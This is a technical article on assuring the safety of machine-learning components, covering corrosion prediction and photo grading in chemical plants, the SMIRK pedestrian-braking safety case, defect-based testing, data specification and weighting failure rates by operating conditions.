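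An interlock also does not prevent every kind of loss. It keeps a leak from becoming a fire by shutting equipment down, but the detector was supposed to help avoid unexpected shutdowns. The Liaison Council usually lets companies choose whether to include indirect losses, such as lost production, when they determine the safety level. But it considers it unavoidable to include them when preventing such losses is part of the system's purpose. If a shutdown would cause more than a minor loss of profit, the detector moves up to the second row of the table. With an operator checking its output, it then needs a full safety assessment, even if the interlocks prevent all injuries and direct damage.

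For the pump, the developers could reasonably claim that the component gave timely warning of all 12 recorded seal leaks, that its true miss rate could be as high as 22%, and that the plant's protection against fire does not depend on it. These claims may be enough to justify installing it as an additional source of warnings. Cancelling patrols or postponing maintenance because the component has raised no alarm would depend on its miss rate being low, and justifying that decision would require data from many more than 12 leaks.

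## Predicting pipe wall thickness and judging corrosion from images

A plant may have records of only a dozen seal leaks, but its engineers can measure the thickness of a pipe wall whenever they can reach the pipe, and an inspector can grade the corrosion in any clear photograph. Developers who choose wall thickness or visible corrosion as the target event therefore have many more labeled examples for training and testing. They still have to decide which kind of corrosion to target, at which location and under which conditions. Two of the seven company examples in the Liaison Council's summary show how these choices affect the data.

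### Estimating thickness from process data

Yokogawa Electric, an industrial automation company, built its machine-learning component for the upper piping of an atmospheric distillation column, the tower where a refinery first separates crude oil. This piping inevitably corrodes from the inside. A 2020 collection of company cases from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) describes the problem at the plant, which was outside Japan. The plant measured wall thickness at a few fixed places, at most once a month. Staff expected one pipe to last seven years, but it was too thin to use after five. They sometimes noticed fast corrosion only when a pipe leaked.

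The component consists of two models and uses only data that the plant already records, such as flow rate, temperature and pressure. The first model estimates the current thickness of the pipe wall, and the second uses those estimates to predict the thickness 30 days ahead. Engineers can check the first model with a gauge on the same day, but they have to wait a month to check the second. Errors in the first model also carry over to the second. If the first estimates a 4.0 mm wall at 4.4 mm, the second starts its forecast 0.4 mm too high. And because the second model receives only past estimates, it cannot account for a change of crude oil planned for next week.

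The plant recorded several hundred process variables. According to METI, a chemist at Yokogawa picked a few dozen that could plausibly cause corrosion. This selection matters because, with hundreds of variables and few thickness measurements, some variables will correlate with the thinning by chance. The analysis then pointed to temperature as the main cause of the substance that drives the corrosion, and Yokogawa checked that the plant's staff found this convincing before fitting an equation.

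Some measurements were missing, and staff had taken others at slightly different spots, so Yokogawa decided to predict the thickness of a stretch of pipe instead of a single point. This was a reasonable way to fit the target event to the available answers, but it weakens the claim because a pipe leaks at its thinnest point, which may be much thinner than the stretch around it.

### Why one type of corrosion

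In its guideline, the Liaison Council tells developers to narrow the task to a specific type of corrosion, because the type determines which combinations of conditions and which data they need. Corrosion inside a pipe depends on what flows through it, how fast and at what pressure. Corrosion on the outside depends more on climate and on salt in the air, which varies with wind direction and distance from the sea, so a data set with every combination of flow and pressure could still be useless for predicting it.

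As an invented example, suppose there are three types of corrosion, each of which depends on five attributes of its own with four values each. One component for all three types would have to cover 4¹⁵ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Narrowing the scope to one type per component would reduce the total to 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072, but engineers would then need to know which type affects each pipe.

Even within one type, dangerous cases may be scarce. The Japan Institute of Plant Maintenance plotted about 1,500 inspection records of corrosion under insulation, where the wrapping around a pipe hides the rust. About 97% showed a loss of 0.2 mm a year or less, leaving only about 45 records of faster corrosion, with a maximum of 0.55 mm a year. A component that predicted "0.2 mm or less" for every pipe would be right 97% of the time but miss every fast-corroding pipe. A random test sample of 100 records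 would contain about three fast cases, and about one such sample in twenty would contain none. A data definition therefore has to set a minimum number of fast cases, because a large total does not guarantee them.

### Separate limits for dangerous and costly errors

If the component predicts that a wall is thicker than it is, engineers postpone the measurement, the wall keeps thinning, and the contents can leak. If it predicts that the wall is thinner than it is, they measure or replace a sound pipe, which wastes money but endangers nobody. The Liaison Council therefore treats the first error as a safety problem and the second as a performance problem, and asks for a separate limit on each. One sentence in the English guideline mixes up the two errors, but the requirement itself is correct.

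A single accuracy figure cannot replace the two limits. A component that always predicts pipe walls 0.2 mm too thick has the same average absolute error as one that always predicts them 0.2 mm too thin, but only the first delays maintenance on pipes that are about to leak.

Developers can make overestimates of thickness less common by subtracting a margin from every prediction, but this makes underestimates more common. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, so that half the predictions are too thick. Subtracting 0.33 mm from every prediction reduces that share to 5%, and subtracting 0.47 mm reduces it to 1%. But if a pipe loses 0.2 mm a year, a margin of 0.47 mm means that engineers will measure it more than two years early on average. The limit on thin predictions helps prevent measurements from being made too early. These margins are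 also based on the assumption that errors are equally large everywhere. Errors are likely to be larger where corrosion is fast and data are few, so a margin calculated from ordinary pipes may be too small there.

The council assumes that no interlock or other independent system would stop a leak from a pipe that has become too thin. Protection depends on the maintenance engineer, who compares the prediction with other sensor data before deciding whether to measure. The nuclear industry also limits the role of machine learning in safety decisions. According to Fukuhara's *Development of Pipe Wall Thinning Prediction Method Using AI*, a conference presentation from the reactor manufacturer Hitachi GE Vernova, nuclear plants do not yet use AI in systems directly related to safety, but companies are adopting it for peripheral tasks such as piping design and preventive maintenance.

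### Testing on pipes that were absent from training

METI reports that when Yokogawa compared the component's predictions with measurements, the predictions reproduced the changes in thinning. METI does not say how large the errors were or whether the component had been trained on data from the same stretches of pipe.

How developers choose the test measurements determines how far the result extends. If they choose them at random from two years of records, a February reading in the test may come from the same pipe as January and March readings in the training data. The component can then do well by interpolating between those readings. To support a claim about other pipes, developers have to keep all the data from some locations out of training. With 20 locations, for example, they could train on 19, test on the twentieth, and repeat this until they have tested on each location once. To support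 a claim about next year, they could train on the first 18 months and test on the last six. A claim about another refinery requires test data from a refinery that contributed no training data.

The number of independent tests also shrinks. The Liaison Council writes that Yokogawa used thickness measurements from 20 locations over two years, whereas METI writes that 20 points supplied process data. Even if there were 20 thickness locations with monthly readings, the 480 values would come from only 20 places. If the component stayed within its limit at all 20, the zero-failure formula would give a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of similar locations where it would fail, compared with 0.6% for 480 independent tests.

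The component may also lead operators to run the column in ways that are rare in the training data. It shows them its estimates, and the analysis behind it has identified the operating conditions that speed up corrosion, so they may avoid those conditions to make the pipes last longer. METI counts longer pipe life among the main benefits.

The council advises engineers to track accuracy by comparing predictions with the actual condition of pipes when they replace them. This is useful, but on its own it would mostly check pipes the component rated as thin. Pipes it wrongly rates as thick stay in service unmeasured. Engineers can correct for this by also measuring a random sample of the pipes it rates as sound.

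### Judging corrosion where pipes rest on beams

The component from Mitsubishi Chemical and the electronics company NEC grades visible corrosion in photographs of the places where pipes touch their support beams. Grade A means the corrosion needs a response, B means it needs follow-up, and C means there is no problem. The Liaison Council explains that inspectors on patrol had an enormous area to cover, could overlook corrosion without anyone noticing, and judged it by qualitative criteria that depended on their skill. Photographs alone do not remove the workload. In *Pipe Corrosion Inspection System based on Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Shimbo, Okada and Matsubara describe experts in chemical plants who already work from images and have too many to examine.

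The restriction to beam contacts probably makes the data definition much shorter, although the council does not give this as the companies' reason. The photographs all show a pipe crossing a beam, so developers do not need examples of valves, flanges and tanks. Labelers can also agree more easily on what counts as an A. But the beam hides the part of the pipe that rests on it, so the claim can cover only corrosion visible around the contact.

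The correct answers are also less reliable than gauge readings, because they are grades given by experienced inspectors. If those inspectors tend to overlook a certain kind of early corrosion, they will grade it C in both the training and the test data, and the test will count the component's mistake as a correct answer. Detailed measurements at a sample of locations graded C would reveal this.

### Paint, snow, insulation and blur

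The council's advice on pipe photographs covers several factors, including paint. Paint changes a pipe's colour without changing its condition, so developers need examples of corroded and sound pipes in every colour the plant uses, including anti-rust paint. If most of the corroded pipes in the data are red, the component may learn to recognise red paint rather than corrosion.

More training data cannot reveal corrosion hidden under snow, so staff have to clear the snow or wait for it to melt. Insulation changes the target event. The council warns that a photograph of an insulated pipe shows the deterioration of the insulation, not the pipe, so a component could grade the insulation perfectly without providing any evidence about the metal.

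Developers can include blurred images in the training data so that the component learns to judge them, but the council cautions that this may make the system more complex and its judgements less certain. Alternatively, they can set rules for taking photographs. This narrows the operating conditions but causes little inconvenience, because people can usually retake a bad picture.

The refiner Idemitsu Kosan went through this process with a component that grades corrosion on the outside of pipes. METI reports that its accuracy was low at first. Some training photographs were unclear, showed too wide an area or were irrelevant, and the data did not cover enough conditions. Idemitsu added and screened data and retrained the component until it reached the target. It also wrote rules on field of view, brightness, backlighting and distance that staff follow when taking photographs on patrol. Of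 the Japanese plant cases, this one comes closest to the full loop of data definition and evaluation. However, Idemitsu changed both the data and the photography conditions, so the final accuracy does not show how much each contributed.

Idemitsu also set separate limits for the two kinds of error. It aimed for 80% accuracy, slightly below that of its specialists but above that of less experienced staff. The other 20% could consist of grades that were too severe and images that the component could not judge. Grades that were too mild had to be as close to zero as possible, and Idemitsu achieved zero. The strength of this result depends on the number of corroded examples in the test. With 50, the upper bound on the rate of overly mild grades would still be 5.8%. The chemical company JSR makes the same trade-off in a simpler way, by having its component judge doubtful images as "corroded" and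 engineers check on site.

### An average that hides backlight

The following numbers are invented. A team tests a component that grades beam contacts on 1,000 new photographs, each from a different location. Before the test, the team decides that the component may grade as C at most 10% of the contacts whose true grade is A or B.

| True grade | Judged A | Judged B | Judged C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
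| A (response required) | 52 | 7 | 1 | 60 |
| B (follow-up required) | 9 | 124 | 7 | 140 |
| C (no problem) | 3 | 57 | 740 | 800 |

The component grades 91.6% of cases correctly, but that figure is of little use because a component that judged everything C would score 80%. The dangerous error occurred in 8 of the 200 corroded locations, or 4%. The costly error, a true C judged A or B, occurred in 60 of 800, or 7.5%. The seven As judged B do not count as dangerous here because an engineer still looks at the photograph, but a plant that waits a year before following up a B should set a limit for these too.

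With eight misses in 200, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 1.7% to 7.7%. At a true rate of 1.7%, eight or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 7.7%, eight or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The whole interval is below 10%, so the component passes.

The team had also planned to compare lighting conditions. In the next table, "backlight" means that the sun or a lamp is behind the pipe.

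| Lighting | Corroded locations | Judged C | Miss rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even light | 170 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.1% to 4.2% |
| Backlight | 30 | 6 | 20% | 7.7% to 38.6% |
| All | 200 | 8 | 4% | 1.7% to 7.7% |

The component misses one in five corroded locations in backlit photographs. This is unlikely to be chance. If lighting made no difference, there would be about a one in 6,000 chance of at least six of the eight misses being among the 30 backlit locations. The average miss rate was as low as 4% only because few photographs were backlit. If half had been backlit, the component would have missed about 10.6% of corroded locations.

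As with the recorded faults in the chemical plant, dividing the data further leaves fewer cases to support each claim. With ten backlit locations of one paint colour and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would still be 26%. A team that tries dozens of divisions after the test will also find some group that looks bad by chance.

### More data, retraining or a narrower range

The first of the team's three options is to collect more backlit photographs for testing. This would make the estimate more precise but would not improve the component. If the component missed 60 of 300 corroded locations in backlight, the interval would narrow to roughly 16% to 25%, and the failure would be clear.

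Retraining with more backlit examples could solve the problem if the photographs still contain enough detail to show the corrosion. The team would then need to test the model on new backlit images with at least 29 corroded locations, none of which it may miss, and repeat the test on evenly lit images.

The team could also exclude backlight from the scope of assurance. The existing results for even light look good enough to support a stricter limit of 5%, but narrowing the scope after a failure requires new test photographs. Testing 59 corroded locations without a miss would be enough, but a component with a true miss rate of 1.2% would have only about an even chance of passing. Testing 124 locations and allowing up to two misses would support the same 5% limit and raise that chance to about 82%.

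To exclude backlit images, staff can photograph the pipe from the other side or at another time of day, and software can reject any image whose background is much brighter than the pipe. If a location is always backlit, an inspector has to examine it in person, because the pipe can still corrode there even though the location is outside the component's scope.

How much a missed location matters also depends on what happens after the component judges it C. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC run their component in parallel with the existing patrols, so an inspector may still find corrosion that it missed. In *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), the Japanese original of its summary, the Liaison Council mentions a future plan in which maintenance staff would no longer check locations judged C. The component's output would then directly determine which locations staff skip, and the council would require a stricter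 assessment even though the component had not changed. In the invented test, the component judged 748 locations C, and eight of them were corroded. Without patrols or other checks, all eight would keep corroding until someone photographed them again, and if the light came from the same direction, the component might well miss them a second time.

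## Detecting pedestrians for automatic emergency braking

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians has to act within seconds on whatever its camera records, whereas an inspector who takes a blurred photograph of a pipe can take another. The car's machine-learning component can cause deaths by missing a person, whom the car may then hit, or by reporting a person who isn't there, which makes the car brake hard for no reason. Engineers call this unnecessary braking ghost braking.

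Developers of such a component can follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. The whole safety case is public, along with its code and data, so outsiders can compare the claims with the results.

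### From a hazard to a data requirement

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, build one for a machine-learning component in six stages:

1. Work out how the component could contribute to a hazard, and give it safety requirements that control this risk.
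2. Turn those into requirements that developers can measure on the component's output.
3. Define, collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and choose one.
5. Have independent people test the chosen model on data its developers have never seen.
6. Install the component in the complete system and test that.

At any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a model does worse than expected, its errors cluster in images with bright sunlight, and the team goes back to collect more such images. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six stages but adds a possible step to this process. If verification reveals conditions under which the component breaks a requirement, developers may have to change the requirement that describes those conditions before gathering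 data for it.

The method requires three separate data sets. Developers train models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. The developers never see the verification data, which other people collect to try to make the model fail. A developer who knew those images could find a model that handles each of them but still fails on others of the same kind.

Hawkins and colleagues trace one requirement from the hazard to the data. As a car approaches a crossing, the component must identify, from 50 metres away, the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Developers need a number to test "correct position", so the requirement sets a maximum error of five pixels. It also sets a minimum accuracy of 93% in detecting people, whatever their pose and throughout a defined range of lighting. Each of these needs suitable data, so the camera must be mounted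 where it will be on the real car, the images must cover every time of day and several kinds of light, and labellers need a rule for which point of a partly hidden person counts as the position.

The 93% figure is the weakest link in this chain. Hawkins and colleagues use it only as an illustration and leave the acceptable risk to the safety analysis of the whole vehicle. Borg and colleagues adopted it for SMIRK and report that they confirmed it in a feasibility study and in system tests. This shows that the component can reach 93% in the simulator, but no test of the component can show whether it is acceptable for a car to overlook the remaining pedestrians.

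### A country road with one pedestrian

SMIRK's developers chose an extremely narrow operational design domain so that they could finish a complete safety case. In this domain, the car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, among open green fields. It is daytime, the weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, so the safety case does not cover a person lying on the road.

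In the target event, the car will hit a pedestrian within four seconds if neither changes course. Radar finds the object and calculates the time to collision. A neural network, the pedestrian detector, then looks for a person in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the detection passes this check and satisfies a few plausibility rules.

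| Hazard | Requirements for the component | Data they call for |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m; miss at most 7% within 50 m | Every type of pedestrian in the domain, from all angles, 10 to 100 m away, from standing still to running |
| Ghost braking | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m; reject objects unlike the training data | Objects other than pedestrians that may appear on the road |

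The limit on false positives is much tighter than the limit on missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case and can do almost nothing when the car brakes by mistake.

Scripts in the simulator generated all the data. Each of the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cylinders, represented everything else a car might meet, with 20 scenarios each. The team divided the data by figure so that no figure in the verification data appeared in training. The developers trained the component on a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes. Engineers from another company then tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

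Automated checks confirmed that the distances and positions in the image varied enough, but they did not reveal that the published list of scenarios has no stationary pedestrians. The data definition requires them and the design domain allows them, but the slowest pedestrian on the list walks at one metre per second. A few of the later braking tests do include a stationary person.

### One limit missed openly, another by changing it

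The next table shows the results on the 208,884 verification images. A detection counts as correct if the component's box and the true box share at least half of the area they cover together.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
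| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The figures in the first two rows are slightly low because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. SMIRK also had to locate people to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres.

The pedestrian detector by itself exceeded the limit on false positives. Its developers had set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on the development data, where the only non-pedestrian object was a cylinder. The rate rose to 0.42% when they tested it on cones and spheres, and the independent engineers measured 0.21% with cubes and pyramids. About half of the false positives in the engineers' test were distant children whom the component had detected but marked with inaccurate bounding boxes. Braking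 for these children would have been correct, but even without them the rate would be at about the limit.

With the anomaly detector, the rate fell to 0.015%, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements. However, the 2.3% in the last row fails the requirement as they wrote it. Their specification allows at most 1% of five-image sequences in which the component misses a pedestrian more than once, but their results table uses a limit of 3%. One of the two limits may be a mistake.

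### The construction worker

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the image contains something new. In the tests, it correctly rejected every simple shape, but it also rejected people.

Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false positives and cancelled 2,762 correct detections. The results by figure show who was affected:

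| Figure in the verification data | Images | Missed by pedestrian detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the most problematic subgroup. But nearly all the children that the component missed were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements no longer apply. Beyond that distance, it missed children in 24% of images. For children within 80 metres, it met the limits that the team checked.

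The construction worker is the more serious problem. All the cancelled detections were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of the 2,762 were of him. The paper doesn't break the results down by figure and distance together, but every figure went through the same scenarios, so he must appear in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9% of them, above the 7% limit. This isn't visible in the 3.2% average, just as the problem with the backlit photographs wasn't visible in the average in the pipe example. His clothes may have looked too different from those of the three figures in training, but the team does not investigate the cause.

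Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it continues to treat that object as one, so a wrong rejection can affect more than a single image. The car braked in every test with the construction worker, but there were only four tests, plus four repeats with slightly altered numbers.

Excluding construction workers from the scope of assurance would not solve the problem, because nobody can keep them off the road. The developers could add this figure to the training data and test again, but a fair test of the new version needs pedestrians that neither network's developers have seen. All eight figures in the catalogue have already been used, three of them in the verification data, so somebody would have to design new ones.

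The anomaly detector has other limits. It checks an object only after the pedestrian detector has reported a person, so it can cancel braking but cannot find a pedestrian that the pedestrian detector missed. The team switched it off for objects less than ten metres away, where it could not tell cylinders from people. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not reject a cone because the cone changed the image too little. The final version examines only the area around the object, which makes it better at recognising strange objects but probably worse at detecting when the car has left its design domain.

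### Braking tests and the missing pairs

The team also tested the complete system, using six attributes such as the pedestrian's appearance, the crossing angle and the car's speed. A tool selected 25 scenarios from the 2,430 possible combinations. These 25 cannot cover every pair of attribute values, although Borg and colleagues write that they provide pairwise coverage. The six appearances and five crossing angles alone form 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. For instance, no scenario has the child coming straight towards the car.

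Only one of the 25 scenarios had a pedestrian coming straight towards the car. She started running from 20 metres away, while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second, about 58 km/h. SMIRK recognised her in the first possible image and braked, but the car hit her at almost full speed. In another scenario, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the collision. The car avoided the pedestrian in the other 23 scenarios and never braked for a simple shape.

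Both collisions counted as passes because the test required only that the car start to brake. That criterion is reasonable for the machine-learning component, which worked as intended. But the result would be poor evidence that SMIRK prevents collisions on this road, so anyone who quotes it has to say whether they are making a claim about the component or about preventing collisions.

### What the simulator cannot show

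Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their results don't transfer to real roads for several reasons, and ghost braking is the clearest example. The simulator contains only what a script puts there, and little besides the clouds changes between scenarios. On a real road, the camera sees signs, bins, bushes, shadows and animals. The false positive rate of 0.015% measures how the component handles cubes and pyramids on an empty road, so it can't be used to predict how often a car would brake for a bush.

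The radar is also simplified. All pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share another, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. The labels are perfect because the simulator generates them from the positions where it drew each person. Human labellers make mistakes, which a real project would have to measure.

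The 202,712 verification images with a pedestrian come from 1,848 scripted scenarios, which together include only three people. As with the 20 pipe locations, the number of independent tests depends on the claim, and for a claim about people the component has never seen, it is three. Even if those three had been random passers-by and the component had passed on all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of people for whom it fails would be 63%.

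Simulation is still useful because it showed, with little effort, that the system could mistake cones for people and a construction worker for an anomaly. A team can use both findings to decide what data to collect on real roads. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over to a real car, and the work on data and deployment to change most. For the final test, *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends data from the same chain of sensors and processing that the finished system will use.

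### Searching for weak conditions

SMIRK's testers found weak subgroups by comparing results for groups they had chosen beforehand. This method cannot find weaknesses under conditions missing from the data. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate how many conditions there may be with a component that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, a total of 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical projects will never have data for every combination, and ask developers to identify the missing ones and explain why each gap is tolerable.

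Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, look for the gaps that are most likely to matter. They borrow an idea from software testing, where a good test is one that can reveal a defect. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of pairs of conditions, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply the measure to the test data. If the result falls short of the target, add data.
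3. Run the component on the new data. If it does worse than before, the data have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Repeat with another measure, to look for other kinds of defect.

They tried this on a component that recognises stop signs and on one that marks the railway track in images from a train. To save effort, they altered existing images instead of collecting new ones.

| Component | Change to the test images | Result before | Result after |
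|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Artificial snow | 3.33% missed | 32.6% missed |
| Stop signs | Synthetic images that activate the network in new ways | 3.33% missed | 98.33% missed |
| Railway track | Artificial fog | 57.7% overlap with the correct areas | 43.9% overlap |
| Railway track | Random sensor noise | 57.9% overlap | Under 5% overlap |

A coverage score can miss important conditions because it counts only the labels someone has listed. In the railway case, the test images included 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Nobody had listed fog, so its absence did not lower the score, and the component turned out to be much worse in fog.

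The figures in the "after" column are not failure rates for actual driving, because step 3 favours images on which the component does badly. The enhanced test set is therefore harder than actual driving by design. A very poor result can also mean that the images are bad. If a person could not recognise the stop sign under the artificial snow either, the failure reveals little about the component. Sahu and Carlan want developers to check whether artificially created defects could occur in the design domain, and they leave open whether synthetic test data can adequately replace real data.

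As in the Japanese plant guideline, the need for difficult cases conflicts with the need for realistic proportions. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to concentrate on difficult conditions, whereas the *Dataset Definition Standard* calls for conditions in the proportions expected in operation when operational performance is being evaluated. A team can meet both needs if it keeps the two datasets separate and doesn't combine their results into a single percentage.

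Once developers find a condition in which the system performs poorly, they have to work out why. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes tests in which an image generator changes the surroundings on a driving track. The researchers count the sections of track where the car makes errors. Errors in only a few sections suggest that the bends there are difficult, while errors all over the track suggest that the new surroundings are the cause.

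Sahu and Carlan also added a monitor that rejects images unlike those the network was trained on. Among the snowy images the monitor accepted, the component missed 7.9% of stop signs, compared with 32.6% without the monitor. They do not report how many images it rejected. If it rejected most of the snowy ones, the car would rely on its fallback for much of the winter.

### Which data to ask for

All of this assumes that somebody has written down which conditions the data must cover. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners from the car and telecommunications industries and found that this often does not happen. Six described missing requirements on variety or missing criteria for completeness. One had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and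 asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should be in darkness, rain or snow. Four said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and Heyn and colleagues attribute part of the problem to undocumented habits.

An interviewee also said that monitoring makes the system lose some correct detections, because every detection has to pass a second check. SMIRK's results show the same loss.

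The researchers interviewed ten people, chosen for their variety, so the results cannot show how common these problems are. But *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports similar problems from another group of interviews. One practitioner sorted camera images by the conditions in the design domain, which revealed what was missing and guided further collection. Another said that some required data, such as images of animals, remain hard to get even when everyone knows they are needed.

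That difficulty can lead developers to define the design domain from the available data, which Heyn and colleagues list among 17 problems. SMIRK is an open example. Its developers looked through the simulator's catalogue, rather than studying who walks along country roads, and concluded that the pedestrians in their domain were the eight figures it offered. The only child among them is a boy, and the only construction worker is a man. The developers later compared the mix with Swedish accident statistics. Half of their figures are men, who account for 57% of pedestrian deaths in Sweden but only 39% of the population, and the team deliberately included more women than the deaths alone would suggest.

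A team can legitimately limit its claim to what the evidence supports. But if it derives the design domain from its archive and then presents that domain as a description of the conditions on the road, data that fully cover the archive's conditions will seem to cover everything the car can encounter.

Safety standards have been slow to provide useful guidance on machine learning. Five of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees found the standards they used unsuitable for it, and one complained that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, does not cover whether data are representative. Sahu and Carlan note that a newer standard, ISO 21448, requires data that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. Borg and colleagues mention ISO 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, only as a future standard. ISO has since published it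 as ISO/PAS 8800, but SMIRK's safety case is older and so does not show what a developer needs to do to comply.

Some recent projects define their data more precisely. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, gives the example of a component that inspects welds. Experts specified the brightness of the image, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way and a shift of at most five millimetres. Unlike "varying weather", limits like these are precise enough for software to check every image against them, both when developers collect the data and when the component is in use.

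Developers also have to keep each image and its altered copies in the same data set. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers reviewed all 454 categories of sign by hand and enlarged their collection by about 30% with altered copies, many of them blurred or noisy. They assigned each original image and its copies to training or testing as a group. Otherwise, the component could have been trained on a sharp photograph and tested on a blurred copy of it.

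Labels need their own checks. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) describes automatic checks during labelling and a final review of a random 5% of the data by DB InfraGO, the German rail infrastructure company. A sample like that gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but is likely to miss rare errors. If ten labels in the dataset were badly wrong, there would be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the reviewers saw none of them. Software can examine every label. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (Freund, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that checks railway data for nine common errors. It can find only the kinds of error its developers included, so people still have to check a sample for others.

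## Estimating one failure rate for traffic-sign recognition and an underwater vehicle

The safety analysis of a whole vehicle usually needs one failure rate for each component, but testing a component separately under each condition gives many. For example, the component that graded corrosion in photographs had a much higher miss rate in backlight than in even light. To combine such rates into one failure rate in use, developers also need to know how often each condition occurs.

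### Weighting each condition by its share of use

An operational profile describes how often developers expect each operating condition or input to occur in use. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use and add up the results:

total failure rate = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ

Here λ is the failure rate in one condition and w is that condition's share. The shares add up to 1, so the conditions must not overlap and must together include everything the claim covers.

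Suppose a component that recognises stop signs has the miss rates in the next table. A commuter drives one car that uses the component, and a company uses another for night deliveries.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share, commuter | Contribution | Share, night deliveries | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.1% | 80% | 0.080% | 20% | 0.020% |
| Rain by day | 0.5% | 15% | 0.075% | 20% | 0.100% |
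| Night | 2% | 5% | 0.100% | 60% | 1.200% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.255% | 100% | 1.320% |

The component and its test results are the same in both vehicles, but the delivery vehicle misses about five times as large a share of stop signs. If the test had contained equal numbers of images from the three conditions, the average failure rate would have been 0.87%, which is wrong for both vehicles. Each condition's share also has to be calculated from the number of stop signs the vehicle passes rather than the distance it drives, because a vehicle that uses motorways at night may drive thousands of kilometres in the dark and pass hardly any stop signs.

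The same effect appears in language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. The evaluators also found that the assumed mix changed the result substantially, but they made up their mixes for illustration rather than measuring what people ask.

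Weighting partly resolves the conflict between testing difficult cases and testing in realistic proportions. Among 3,000 stop signs chosen at random from the commuter's trips, only about 150 would be seen at night. The team can instead test 1,000 signs in each condition, which gives a much better estimate of the failure rate at night, and then apply the weights.

A good total can hide poor performance in one condition, as it did with the construction worker in the braking system. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore checks a weighted total and, separately, a minimum success rate for every critical condition. In its example, one condition has a success rate of 86%, below the required 95%. Changes in how the robot is used can raise or lower the weighted total, but this condition fails its minimum however often it occurs.

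### From a test result to a claim about stop signs

Weights account for conditions inside the intended range. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) also accounts for what happens outside that range, what a monitor catches during operation, and errors in the test data. Its example is a component that looks for stop signs on public streets in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs when the component misses a stop sign and does not mark its answer as doubtful. The target is a failure rate of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. All the figures are illustrative assumptions.

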